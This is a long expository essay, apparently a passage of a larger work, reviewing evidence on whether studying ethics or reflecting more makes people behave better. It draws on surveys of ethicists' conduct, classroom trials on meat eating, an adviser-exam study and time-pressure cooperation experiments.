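Ethicists differ from their colleagues in what they think is right. In 2009, Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors in five American states and received answers from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The respondents rated various acts on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own behaviour.

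The groups disagreed most about regularly eating the meat of mammals. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought it was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the other professors. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the other professors. The contrast between opinion and behavior was even sharper among women philosophers born in 1960 or later. Eighty-one percent of them thought eating meat was bad, but 38 percent had eaten it at their last evening meal, almost exactly the same rate as everyone else in the survey.

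The researchers asked about a single meal because it is harder to misreport than a general habit. People also reported how many meat meals they ate in a week, and those answers were too low to be true. Among those who claimed one a week, 21 percent had eaten meat the previous evening, when at most about 14 percent should have. So it is hard to interpret the finding that 27 percent of ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 20 and 13 percent in the other groups.

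Ethicists seem to have followed their opinions about eating meat roughly as well as other professors followed theirs. Among ethicists who thought eating meat was bad, 27 percent had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52 percent of those who did not think so. Among professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23 and 51 percent. Overall, 37 percent of ethicists and 45 percent of these other professors had eaten meat. If 60 percent of the other professors had thought eating meat was bad, as among ethicists, about 34 percent of them would have eaten it (0.60 × 23 + 0.40 × 51), which is close to the ethicists' rate.

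This means that even a very large difference in opinion should produce only a modest difference in behavior, which a survey of this size could miss. It doesn't show that the opinions caused people to avoid meat, since some will have stopped eating it first and found reasons later. The other philosophers also don't fit the pattern, because they had milder views than the ethicists but ate slightly less meat.

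There is a similar gap in charitable giving. Only 9 percent of ethicists thought that the typical professor need not give anything, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. The ethicists who named a figure above zero recommended an average of 5.9 percent of income, but those who had given anything reported an average of 3.7 percent. Professors outside philosophy recommended less (4.8 percent) but gave almost as much as ethicists did (3.6 percent). Their recommendations also correlated more strongly with their own giving (0.62, compared with 0.33 among ethicists). Some ethicists may be like the person Singer described, who accepts a reason to give to Oxfam but has no desire to.

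By contrast, ethicists who thought voting was more important did vote more often (a correlation of 0.36), while among professors outside philosophy there was no relationship (0.01). Those ethicists may have been acting on principle, but ethicists as a group voted no more than anyone else, so it is just as likely that those who voted often had persuaded themselves that voting matters. Across all the issues, the average correlation between opinion and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

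### Are the duties too small?

Most of the measures concern minor acts. A philosopher who leaves a cup behind might still have better judgment than other people when the stakes are high. Schwitzgebel calls this the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis and tests it on German philosophers under Hitler in *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis* (2020).

George Leaman's *Heidegger im Kontext* (1993) lists all the philosophy professors in Germany from 1932 to 1945 and what is known of their dealings with the Nazi regime. In 1932, 179 of them held the *habilitation*, a qualification beyond the doctorate that is roughly comparable to tenure. Of these, 58 (32 percent) joined the Nazi party or, in a few cases, only one of its paramilitary organisations. Estimates for all German professors are between 21 and 25 percent. The party barred 22 of the 179 philosophers as Jewish, so the share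 among those who could have joined was 37 percent.

Those who joined were not simply protecting their jobs, since about a third of the non-Jewish philosophers neither joined nor suffered any severe penalty, and many of these went on teaching past 1940. At least 30 philosophers belonged to the SA or SS or worked with the racial theorist Alfred Rosenberg. Familiarity with Kant, who held that people must treat one another as ends in themselves, did little to keep philosophers from supporting the Nazis. In 1935 the new editor of *Kant-Studien*, a leading German philosophy journal, put it at the service of the "German Revolution" and claimed to be keeping to the true spirit of Kant.

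This evidence is preliminary. Schwitzgebel did not separate ethicists from other philosophers, because the division was less sharp at the time, and the estimates for other professors are not strictly comparable. The Nazi regime dismissed, imprisoned or otherwise severely punished another 47 philosophers, some for their family connections and some for their politics, so philosophers may also have been unusually common among those who resisted, though nobody seems to have counted. Schwitzgebel concludes only that philosophers were not especially unlikely to support the Nazis, which makes the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis look doubtful.

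### Other objections

The bioethicist Craig Klugman argues in *Are ethicists more or less ethical* that the surveys can't be used to settle whether ethicists are more ethical, because they include only philosophers. Most people in bioethics, including those who advise doctors and families on real cases, trained in other fields. This is a fair limit on the findings, since someone who works at patients' bedsides may learn things that a lecturer on moral theory does not.

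Klugman also calls the list of duties arbitrary. Respondents could reject a duty by marking the act as morally neutral, but on most issues few did. Large majorities of all three groups thought it good to vote and bad to ignore students' emails. Schwitzgebel and Rust also scored each respondent on five acts, leaving out the two most debatable items, eating meat and paying dues to an academic society. Ethicists averaged 3.0 out of 5, other philosophers 2.8 and other professors 3.1.

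Some of his examples of missing context do not apply to the American survey. He imagines a respondent who has not called his mother because she is dead, and a gay man barred from giving blood. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared recent contact only among respondents whose mothers were alive, and blood donation only among those eligible to donate.

He is right that people describe themselves too favourably. Among the 122 respondents who claimed to answer every email from a student and had been sent all three of the researchers' test messages, only 31 percent had answered all three. Some said afterwards that they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised. Among philosophers who did not appear on the American Philosophical Association's membership list, 44 percent of ethicists and 39 percent of the others said they were members. But exaggeration can hide a difference between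 groups only if one group exaggerates more, and wherever the researchers could check, the groups' answers were about equally unreliable. Only five of the 17 combined measures depend on people's reports of their own good or bad conduct.

Another worry is that 42 percent of the professors never returned the survey. Public records and the test emails show that respondents voted slightly more often than nonrespondents (1.17 times a year against 1.03) and answered slightly more of the three emails (1.8 against 1.6), so they were probably somewhat more dutiful than those who didn't respond. This affects the comparison only if less dutiful ethicists and less dutiful historians returned the survey at different rates.

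A further objection is that professors already behave well, which leaves ethicists little room to stand out. This is true of voting, since 96 percent of the respondents whom the researchers could trace voted in the 2008 presidential election, compared with 62 percent of eligible Americans. It is much less true of answering emails, about 40 percent of which got no reply, or of donating blood. Comparing ethicists with the general public would create a worse problem, because any difference could be due to their education or income. The studies support the conclusion that ethicists behave no better than other academics, but not that they behave no better than the average citizen.

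Some philosophers reply that ethicists were never meant to be good. Daily Nous' *Immoral Moral Philosophers* describes how Schwitzgebel discusses this defence, which he names after Max Scheler, a German Catholic ethicist whose private life was notoriously at odds with his teaching. Schwitzgebel thinks the best version, though too simple, is that ethicists "are supposed to be scholars, not saints". This has some force as an excuse, and it also makes ethicists a weaker test of whether studying ethics improves behaviour than they first appear, because people who study ethics as a puzzle may benefit less morally than people who study it in order to live better.

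### Germany and China

For years, all of the evidence came from Schwitzgebel, Rust and their collaborators. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On the great majority of issues, ethicists again reported behaving no better than other academics. The finding about opinions replicated less well, since ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than their colleagues on some issues.

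Vegetarianism was the exception. German-speaking ethicists had stricter views about eating meat than other professors and also reported eating less of it. The same tendency had been weak and inconsistent in the United States.

*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2024) repeated the survey in mainland China and added three questions about Confucian virtues. Of the 4,482 professors approached, 368 responded, or about 8 percent, so the respondents may well be untypical. On most issues ethicists did not differ significantly from other professors. They had stricter views about eating meat and about paying the fees of academic societies, and their reported behavior was consistent with those views. Most of the Chinese professors considered eating meat morally neutral. The professors also tended to believe that ethical reflection makes people behave better, but their answers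 gave little support to that belief.

If reflection does lead people to eat less meat but not to phone their mothers more often, three explanations are plausible. One is that emotion reinforces the argument, since a person who has read about slaughterhouses may feel disgust and pity as well as agreeing with the conclusion. Another is that people perceive the sacrifices differently, and the thought of a large one can put them off acting on a principle they accept. A third is that vegetarians are a recognised social group that someone can join, while people who answer emails are not. These are hypotheses, and they would also have to explain why the pattern is weaker in America.

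Rust and Schwitzgebel suggest a simpler explanation, that ethicists can give serious professional attention to only a few practical questions and may improve their behaviour only on those. Eating animals is a standard topic in ethics, unlike returning library books. Consistent with this explanation, only 3 percent of the audience at sessions on environmental ethics left rubbish behind, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. But the 3 percent was 2 people out of 67, when about 8 would have been normal, and tidy people may already be more interested in the environment.

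### Why expertise might make so little difference

The most pessimistic explanation is that moral reflection has no effect on conduct. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who compares reasoning to a lawyer defending whatever the client already feels, has cited the ethicists as evidence. Their conduct fits his view, but their opinions fit it less well, because people who reasoned only to excuse themselves would be unlikely to adopt a principle that condemns what they eat.

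A milder version is that reflection changes opinions but not conduct. This explains the American results on meat and charity fairly well. If it were true in general, though, ethicists' conduct should match their opinions less closely than other people's does, and across the issues as a whole there was no such difference. The finding about German-speaking vegetarians is also evidence against it, as is a trial in which students bought slightly less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it.

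Perhaps reflection has good and bad effects that cancel out. In one of Rust and Schwitzgebel's examples, a woman who would rather stay at home reflects, decides that she has a duty to vote, and goes. Someone else uses the same skills to justify stealing a library book. People may also use reflection to work out whether it is morally permissible to do less than the best. A man relaxing on the sofa while his wife washes up already knows that it would be better to help. He is wondering whether he is allowed not to, and half the time he may rightly conclude that he is.

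This explanation can be tested. If some ethicists had become much better people and others much worse, ethicists should vary more than their colleagues. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust scored everyone on seven kinds of conduct, the scores varied equally in all three groups. Each ethicist might instead improve in some ways and get worse in others. In that case, ethicists should do worst where an act is tempting and almost everyone agrees that it is wrong, because a clever excuse is most useful there. The missing books fit this prediction, but the conference fees, which were just as easy to dodge, do not. It would also be quite a coincidence for the two effects to balance so closely for emails, fees, litter and blood donation.

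No coincidence is needed if people take their standard from those around them. Schwitzgebel (2019) argues in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* that most people notice how their peers typically behave and try to be neither much better nor much worse. An ethicist might become convinced that everyone ought to give away a tenth of their income, but see that her colleagues give 3 or 4 percent and give about that much herself. She does not fit the simple model, because she stops making sacrifices once she has matched her colleagues, however much good another gift would do.

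Schwitzgebel's idea accounts for strict opinions combined with ordinary conduct, which is the main pattern in the American data. It could also account for the vegetarians, since avoiding meat is normal in a department where half the ethicists have given it up. But this flexibility is a weakness, because almost any result will fit unless someone specifies in advance who a person's peers are. Most people also believe that they are morally better than average, so if they were aiming for the middle, they could behave less well until they no longer believed this. The idea might survive this objection if it said that people aim to be slightly better than those around them. Either way, evidence that people copy their peers does not establish what they are aiming for.

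The last explanation is that ethicists may not have started out like everyone else. Perhaps the subject attracts people whose moral feelings are weaker than average and who want to work out what everyone else is so sure about. Reflection might then have improved them a good deal, but only to the level of their colleagues. If so, the refined reading would be right, but comparing ethicists with other professors would not show it.

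Rust and Schwitzgebel point out that such people should do well where ordinary feelings are a poor guide, as they may be about distant famines or farm animals, and badly at everyday courtesy, where feelings are usually a good guide. The results on vegetarianism lean towards the first prediction. There is no sign that ethicists are less courteous, since they answered students, kept quiet during talks and telephoned their mothers about as often as other philosophers did. A proper test would have to measure people's conduct before they took up ethics and again years later.

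## Trials of ethics teaching

In a trial of ethics teaching, researchers start with similar people and teach only some of them, so the results don't depend on what ethicists were like before they took up the subject. Recording students' conduct without asking them about it also helps, because a student who has just discussed the case against eating meat may guess which answer the researchers hope for.

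### An hour on eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided the students in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. The other read an essay in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when giving it to charity could save a life. Each group discussed its reading for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and received a link to an optional campaign film.

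The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the 1,143 students in the analysis, who did not know that anyone would look at their receipts. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a limit that excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. Only one student appeared to have become a vegetarian, so the drop came mainly from many students eating somewhat less meat.

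Two of the three philosophers, Cokelet and Singer, had expected students to buy less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, had found little difference in behavior between ethicists and their colleagues, and expected no detectable change.

The assignment was close to random only in the spring term, when pairs of discussion groups met at the same hour and the university filled them a few places at a time, which was not possible in the autumn. The teaching assistants who taught the meat classes were also all vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic. The researchers gave every student a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant as a second measure, and the same share of voucher users in each group, 10 percent, chose a meatless meal. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, so this result can't rule out an effect slightly smaller than the one in the receipts.

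### With and without the film

In the follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) had 730 students read and discuss Rachels's article. They had receipts for only 113 of these students, whose larger purchases contained meat 51 percent of the time before the class and 42 percent afterwards. Among 226 students outside the courses, the figure was 52 percent before and 53 percent after.

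The researchers in this study did not randomly assign students to study meat ethics. They picked comparison students whose student numbers were next to those of the 113 philosophy students, and students who choose philosophy may differ from those who don't. But the two groups bought meat about equally often before the class, and it is hard to see why only the philosophy students would have cut down in the same weeks if the class hadn't caused it.

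The researchers did control who saw the film, which contained footage from factory farms, and showed it in about half of the discussion groups. Most teaching assistants led groups of both kinds, and students were not told in advance that only some groups would see a film. Opinions changed about as much in groups that saw the film as in groups that did not. Purchases may have changed more with the film, since meat fell from 30 to 21 percent of all purchases among students who saw it and from 30 to 25 percent among those who did not. The drop among students who did not see it was only just statistically significant, and the sample was too small to establish that the film made a difference.

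The effect did not require a vegetarian teacher. Most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and their students cut down on it about as much (from 28 to 23 percent of all purchases) as the students of vegetarians did (from 30 to 23 percent).

The class also raised the share of students who agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, from 37 to 54 percent. But this shift seems too small to explain the fall of 9 percentage points in meat purchases. After the class, meat was in 35 percent of the larger purchases made by students who thought eating it unethical and in 50 percent of those made by the rest. If 17 percent of the students had changed their minds and begun to buy meat at the lower rate, meat purchases would have fallen by only 0.17 × 15, or about 2.6 percentage points.

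This calculation is rough, because a person's opinion can grow stronger without crossing from disagreement to agreement. But it suggests that many students ate less meat without changing their opinion of whether this was wrong. Some may have thought all along that eating meat was wrong and only now acted on it, like Aristotle's man who has knowledge without using it. Others may have learned how much the animals suffer. In the simple model, that raises a student's estimate of the harm of a meal and can change what the student buys while *a* stays the same. The trials are good evidence that teaching can improve conduct, assuming that eating less factory-farmed meat is an improvement, but weaker evidence that it changes how much people care.

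### An argument for giving

The charity group served as a control for the meat group, but its answers also help show whether Singer's essay persuaded students. Asked whether they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries, these students averaged −0.33 on an agreement scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.04 among students who had read about meat. They were also no more likely to consider such spending unethical. The essay may have annoyed them, or they may have realised how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury.

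The result shows only that the argument did not make these students more willing to give up their comforts. The argument might still raise money, since the trial did not record donations and someone can give more to charity while still buying luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also cite research suggesting that emotional appeals can substantially affect how much people donate, but such appeals can work on someone who never considers whether an argument is sound.

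### Three years of lunches

The receipts from Riverside covered only weeks or months. In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) followed 213 students at Occidental College in Los Angeles for much longer, tracking more than 100,000 meals. They randomly chose which of ten economics classes would hear a talk about meat. The talk spent about 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on health, and ended by encouraging students to eat less meat. The other classes learned about economic inequality.

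Accounts of the first year differ. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat purchases fell from about 58 to 54 percent, but that the drop had roughly disappeared by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, which summarizes the original study, reports that the drop was strongest in the first semester but still statistically significant over the full academic year.

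The longer follow-up supports a lasting effect. Compared with the control group, students who had heard the talk reduced their meat purchases by 4.6 percentage points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. Much of that growth reflects changes in which students were still at the college. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the reductions were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points, similar enough that the effect may have held steady.

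With only ten classes to assign, chance could easily have made the groups unequal, and the students who heard the talk were buying less meat even before it (59 percent of meals, against 66 percent in the control group). Jalil and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each student's purchases with that student's earlier ones. The talk's health advice is a more serious limitation for the question of values, because a student could have given up beef to protect his own heart rather than as a sacrifice for others.

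### An exam for investment advisers

Many people who want to sell investment advice in the United States must pass an exam called the Series 66. Until the end of 2009, 80 percent of the exam covered rules and ethics, and the rest covered technical material. From January 2010, the two parts had equal weight. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more questions on rules and ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct.

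Better knowledge of the rules probably doesn't fully explain why these advisers broke fewer of them. MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019) reports a similar gap for fraud, theft and deception, which people rarely commit out of ignorance. Sutherland suggests there that ethics training makes people value their reputations more and makes misconduct more psychologically distressing. Concern for reputation would deter people by raising the expected penalty, while greater distress would be closer to a change in values. The two are hard to separate in this study. Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave firms hit by scandal, but they may have done so out of conscience or to protect their own names.

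Nobody assigned advisers to one exam or the other. According to the Hedge Fund Law Blog, the pass mark also rose to 75 percent on the day the new version began. Candidates who passed the harder exam should have been more able on average. Since more able people tend to commit fewer offences, this would hide part of the effect. On the other hand, candidates who hurried to sit the exam before it became harder may have been unusually well organised. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that differences in who took the exam do not explain the result. The records also cover only misconduct that came to light.

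The exam affected the least experienced advisers most. In *Study finds ethics can be taught* (2020), Sutherland reports that it had little or no effect on people who had committed misconduct in their previous role.

### What evaluations of ethics courses usually measure

Few evaluations of ethics courses have records of behaviour as good as restaurant receipts or misconduct files. *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024) reviewed 86 publications on courses that teach scientists to do honest and careful research. Thirteen claimed that such teaching improves behaviour, and eight claimed that it cannot. Most studies of behaviour relied on self-reports, so the thirteen favourable claims are weak evidence. Only three of the 86 publications mentioned observing people to assess a course, while 31 mentioned unvalidated surveys.

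Crean and colleagues cite a study that illustrates the danger. In it, 93 percent of participants believed they were honest and trustworthy, and 73 percent of the same people admitted they had recently lied or cheated.

The case that courses improve test answers is stronger. Thirty-six publications claimed that teaching makes researchers more aware of ethical problems, and two claimed that it cannot. Eleven claimed that it improves reasoning, and four denied this. But a scientist who recognises a problem in an exam may still ignore it in the laboratory. Ethical Systems' *Teaching ethics* describes a 2012 study by Simha, Armstrong and Albert in which education and training in business ethics improved students' attitudes to cheating but had no significant effect on how much they cheated.

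In Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), two reviewers of the research say that training about plagiarism seemed more effective than general training. They also complain that some studies gave the number and length of the sessions but nothing about the curriculum, so nobody could repeat the course even if it had worked.

### Why a class might do what a career does not

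An hour's discussion can change what students eat, yet decades of ethics leave professors behaving much like their colleagues. For meat, this contrast may be partly due to how the effects were measured. The American survey included only about 200 ethicists and 200 other philosophers, so chance alone could move the difference between them by about 9 percentage points in either direction. The Riverside classes reduced meat purchases by 6 to 9 points, and a career in ethics could have had as large an effect without showing up in the survey. The trials could detect an effect of that size because they compared the same students before and after the class, over thousands of purchases.

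That does not explain why ethicists do no better on fees, emails and litter. The best-supported explanation is that the successful classes taught people about the specific thing that researchers then measured. A student who has decided to eat less meat knows what to do at the next meal, whereas someone who has decided to avoid luxuries must first work out what counts as one. The results on plagiarism and the adviser exam also fit this explanation. The exam covered many duties, but it spelled them out as rules for a specific job. Ethicists may never have taught or taken a class on unpaid conference fees. The Riverside researchers did not check whether students who ate less meat also became more honest or more generous.

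The ease of avoiding meat probably helped. At Occidental, every food station offered a meatless main course, and Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* notes that it cost no more than the meat. But the restaurant that took the Riverside vouchers also advertised attractive vegan dishes, and nine out of ten students in both groups bought meat there. No trial made avoiding meat easier for some students than for others, so the effect of ease is unknown.

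The evidence on novelty is mixed. Most of the Riverside students had probably heard arguments for vegetarianism before, and the Occidental effect lasted long after the talk could have felt new. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has a different version of the idea, that professors no longer respond because philosophy already changed them as undergraduates. This would fit the findings that ethicists and other philosophers eat meat at slightly lower rates than other professors, and that the adviser exam had a greater effect on newcomers. Final-year students at Occidental did not respond to the talk at all, but there were only 15 of them.

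People may also change more readily when those around them are changing. A class can change what a student believes other students think, whereas an ethicist who changes her mind still works among the same colleagues. At the end of each class in the second Riverside study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5 percent in one discussion group to 79 percent in another. In one room, a student announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. The adviser exam also had less effect in firms where misconduct was common, although such firms may hire people who care less about rules. However, the teaching assistants' own diets had no detectable effect on what students bought, and nobody asked the students what they thought their classmates were eating.

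## Experiments on reasoning: thinking longer, and arguing for what one already wants

Psychologists have suggested two ways that better reasoning could make conduct worse, as the eroded reading claims. People's first impulses may be generous, so that thinking mainly gives them time to notice what they would give up by being generous. Or skilled reasoners may be better than others at finding arguments for what they already want to do.

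### Ten seconds to decide

The best-known test of the first idea uses a *public goods game*. Four strangers each receive $4 and decide separately how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each leaves with $8. If one person contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, that person leaves with $10 and the others with $6. Each dollar in the pot costs its contributor a net 50 cents and gives the other three people a total of $1.50, so in the simple model a person contributes only if *a* is above one third.

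In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. Among the players who kept to these limits, those told to decide quickly contributed more.

Rand's explanation is the *social heuristics hypothesis*. In everyday life people usually meet again, so cooperating tends to benefit them and becomes a habit. Someone in a hurry follows the habit even in a one-off game, while someone who stops to think notices that cooperating won't benefit them this time. This resembles Kanazawa and Fontaine's explanation of why less able students cooperated more with a stranger. If Rand is right, thinking makes people behave worse by correcting their mistake about the situation, without making them care less, and their *a* was already too low for them to cooperate in a one-off game. So even clear support for the hypothesis would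 fit the intact reading better than the eroded one.

Other experimenters have tried to suppress deliberation without a time limit. Some make people hold a seven-digit number in memory while they decide, or tire them with a demanding task first. Others ask people to trust their intuition, or to write about a time when a gut feeling served them well. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) reviews the weaknesses of these methods and of time limits. Under a time limit, players can still think for as long as they like while they read the instructions. Memory tasks can suppress deliberation but can't encourage it, and tiring people may not reduce their self-control. People who read the word "intuition" in their instructions may guess what sort of choice the experimenter expects.

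*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies with a total of 17,647 participants. Promoting intuition over deliberation increased *pure* cooperation, which doesn't pay the person who cooperates, by 17.3 percent. It had no significant effect on *strategic* cooperation, which can pay, such as making a fair offer in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject a low one. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, since a calculating person has no reason to hold back when cooperation is profitable.

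### The players who missed the deadline

Many people told to decide within 10 seconds take longer, and the original analysis left them out. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, explain how excluding them can create an apparent effect when there is none. Suppose that half of all players decide quickly and contribute 60 percent of their money, the other half decide slowly and contribute 40 percent, and time pressure changes nobody's contribution. In the hurried group, the slow deciders miss the deadline, and if the researchers drop them, the remaining players average 60 percent. In the other group everyone can wait, so nobody is dropped and the average is 50 percent. Time pressure then seems to raise contributions by 10 percentage points.

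Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, and each laboratory registered its plans in advance. Two thirds of the hurried players missed the deadline. Among players who followed the instructions, the hurried ones contributed 10.4 percentage points more than the others, but they contributed 0.4 points less when the researchers counted everyone.

Counting people who ignored the deadline dilutes any effect it had on the rest, but dilution alone would not hide a large effect. If hurrying had raised the contributions of the third who answered in time by 10 points, the whole group's average would have risen by more than 3 points.

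A fairer test would get nearly everyone to answer in time. Isler, Maule and Starmer tried this in *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) and found more cooperation under time pressure. They believed theirs was the first such result from researchers unconnected to Rand's group. However, a later experiment with 1,280 practising Christians found no support for the hypothesis. Across the research, studies in which more people followed the instructions have not found clearly larger effects.

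In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), Capraro and Cococcioni put the deadline on the same screen as the instructions, so that players couldn't think before the clock started. Under this more extreme time pressure, people cooperated less. They may have had too little time to understand the game, but the result counts against the view that people's very first impulse is to cooperate.

### What the pooled results show

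A larger analysis of 82 cooperation experiments, with 29,315 participants, counted people whether or not they had followed the instructions. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points, roughly a third of Rand's main estimate. Without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason, the effect was 1 point, which chance could explain. A single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to reliably detect an effect that small.

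People who read "follow your heart" may take it as a request to be nice. That is a simpler explanation than supposing that an appeal to emotion is the only method that really changes how people decide, since the hypothesis doesn't explain why such an appeal should work when a deadline or a memory task doesn't.

Rand replied with a new analysis of 91 experiments on pure cooperation, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019). He argued that the sceptical result came from leaving out games in which one player moves after the other. But adding those games to the larger analysis did not restore a significant effect, so their omission doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

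Promoting intuition also has no clear effect on how much money people give away. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 60 experiments in which 12,574 people could give to a stranger or a charity. The average effect of promoting intuition was −0.015 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.041. It made people significantly less generous in eight experiments and significantly more generous in five, and the other 47 found no significant difference.

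An average effect of zero could still result from opposite effects in different people. Fromell and colleagues ran an experiment to test this. If impulse and reflection lead to different choices, choosing between one's own interest and someone else's should use up willpower, whether the impulse is selfish or generous. They found no sign that it did.

In *Estimating Heterogeneity in Intuitive Prosociality*, Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik (2025) tested whether time pressure affects generosity more in some groups than in others. A representative sample of 1,390 Norwegians played a dictator game with or without time pressure. The effect of time pressure hardly varied between groups, and there were about as many significant results as chance would produce. They conclude that earlier links between intuition and generosity were probably false positives.

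Honesty may be different. *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* (Margoni, Nava and colleagues, 2026) summarises research as showing that intuition favours lying when the victim is abstract, such as an experimenter's budget, but not when the victim is a particular person. Thinking would then make people more honest when the victim is abstract, which is also the situation in which Israeli soldiers with higher test scores seemed to lie less about their dice rolls.

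### Whose first impulse?

Some researchers still think the answer depends on the person. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* combined results from 5,232 people and found that strongly prosocial people cooperated quickly, strongly selfish people defected quickly, and people with weaker preferences took longer. The most likely reason is that easy choices take less time. On this view, a slow choice often means the person was torn, and doesn't show that reflection made them kinder or meaner.

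In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026) studied 652 people, mostly Italian students. Each chose how to divide 96 points among themselves and three strangers. The most selfish option gave the chooser 30 points and the others 51, 9 and 6. The most generous gave the chooser 24 and the others 42, 18 and 12. Slower choices were modestly less generous among people who described themselves as good at seeing things from another's point of view, but the researchers found no clear relationship among people who rated themselves low on this.

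They suggest that people who readily imagine others' positions notice the benefit to others first and their own loss only on reflection. But the experiment did not control how long anyone thought. A different measure of empathy, how much people feel for others, showed the opposite pattern, which makes either result harder to trust.

For questions about competence, a person's general habit of reflection matters more than a few extra seconds of thought. Psychologists often measure this habit with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues did not find that perspective taking altered the link between scores on such puzzles and generosity. In an earlier study by Pancotto and Righi (2021), more reflective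 people were more generous among those who were naive about how others would play a guessing game, but less generous among those who were strategic about it. If reflection generally eroded concern for others, it should have reduced generosity in both groups.

Children's ability to reason grows quickly, so comparing children of different ages offers another kind of evidence. Margoni and colleagues gave 537 Italian-speaking children aged 3 to 10 choices about sharing candies, lying and accepting unfair offers. They randomly assigned the children either to answer within 10 seconds or to wait before answering, and about 95 percent of the hurried children answered in time. At age 3, the hurried children behaved more prosocially than those who had to wait. The gap narrowed with age and had disappeared by 9 or 10, because among the children who had to wait, older ones behaved more prosocially than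 younger ones. The hurried children's behaviour did not clearly change with age.

The study compared different children of different ages, so the older ones had also had more schooling and more practice at sharing. Waiting may also be harder for a three-year-old who is looking at candies. But if better reasoning made children less generous, the older children who had time to think should have been less generous than the younger ones, and they were more generous.

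### How an excuse works

The second suspicion is that people reason toward conclusions they already want. In *rationalisation*, a person who wants to do something sees an objection, such as harm to someone else, and looks for a reason to set it aside. They examine unwelcome arguments closely and accept welcome ones with little scrutiny, stop looking once they have a good enough reason, and then believe that this reason led them to their conclusion.

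*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) gives the example of a person deciding whether to take a second cookie from a batch meant to be shared with colleagues. Honest reflection might persuade him to leave it. Suppose that the cookie is worth 3 to him, that taking it costs the others 12, and that his *a* is 0.3. Taking it scores 3 − (0.3 × 12) = −0.6, so he leaves it. If he talks himself into believing that the cost is only 8, because half the office is on a diet, the score rises to 3 − (0.3 × 8) = +0.6, and he takes the cookie even though he cares about his colleagues as much as before.

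Rationalisation can make people behave worse without changing their values. It is like an ordinary mistake, except that it reliably favours the person who makes it. More information will not necessarily correct it, because someone who is good with evidence may also be good at explaining it away.

### Arithmetic and politics

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested whether skill with numbers has this effect in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment and asked what the results implied. In one version, the experiment was about a skin cream:

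| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75 percent of those who used the cream and 84 percent of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have made things worse. Many people see that 223 is the largest number and decide that the cream works. People who were better with numbers were more likely to get the right answer.

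Other participants saw the same figures relabelled as crime data from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some people, which reversed the correct answer. Numerate participants now did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate.

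A plausible explanation is that people check their first impression only if they dislike it. Numerate people would then do the division and find the right answer only when their first impression is unwelcome, so their skill would improve accuracy mostly when the right answer is one they like. Using skill selectively in this way isn't quite the same as using it to deceive oneself. It can also be reasonable to distrust surprising figures because of what one already knows about gun laws.

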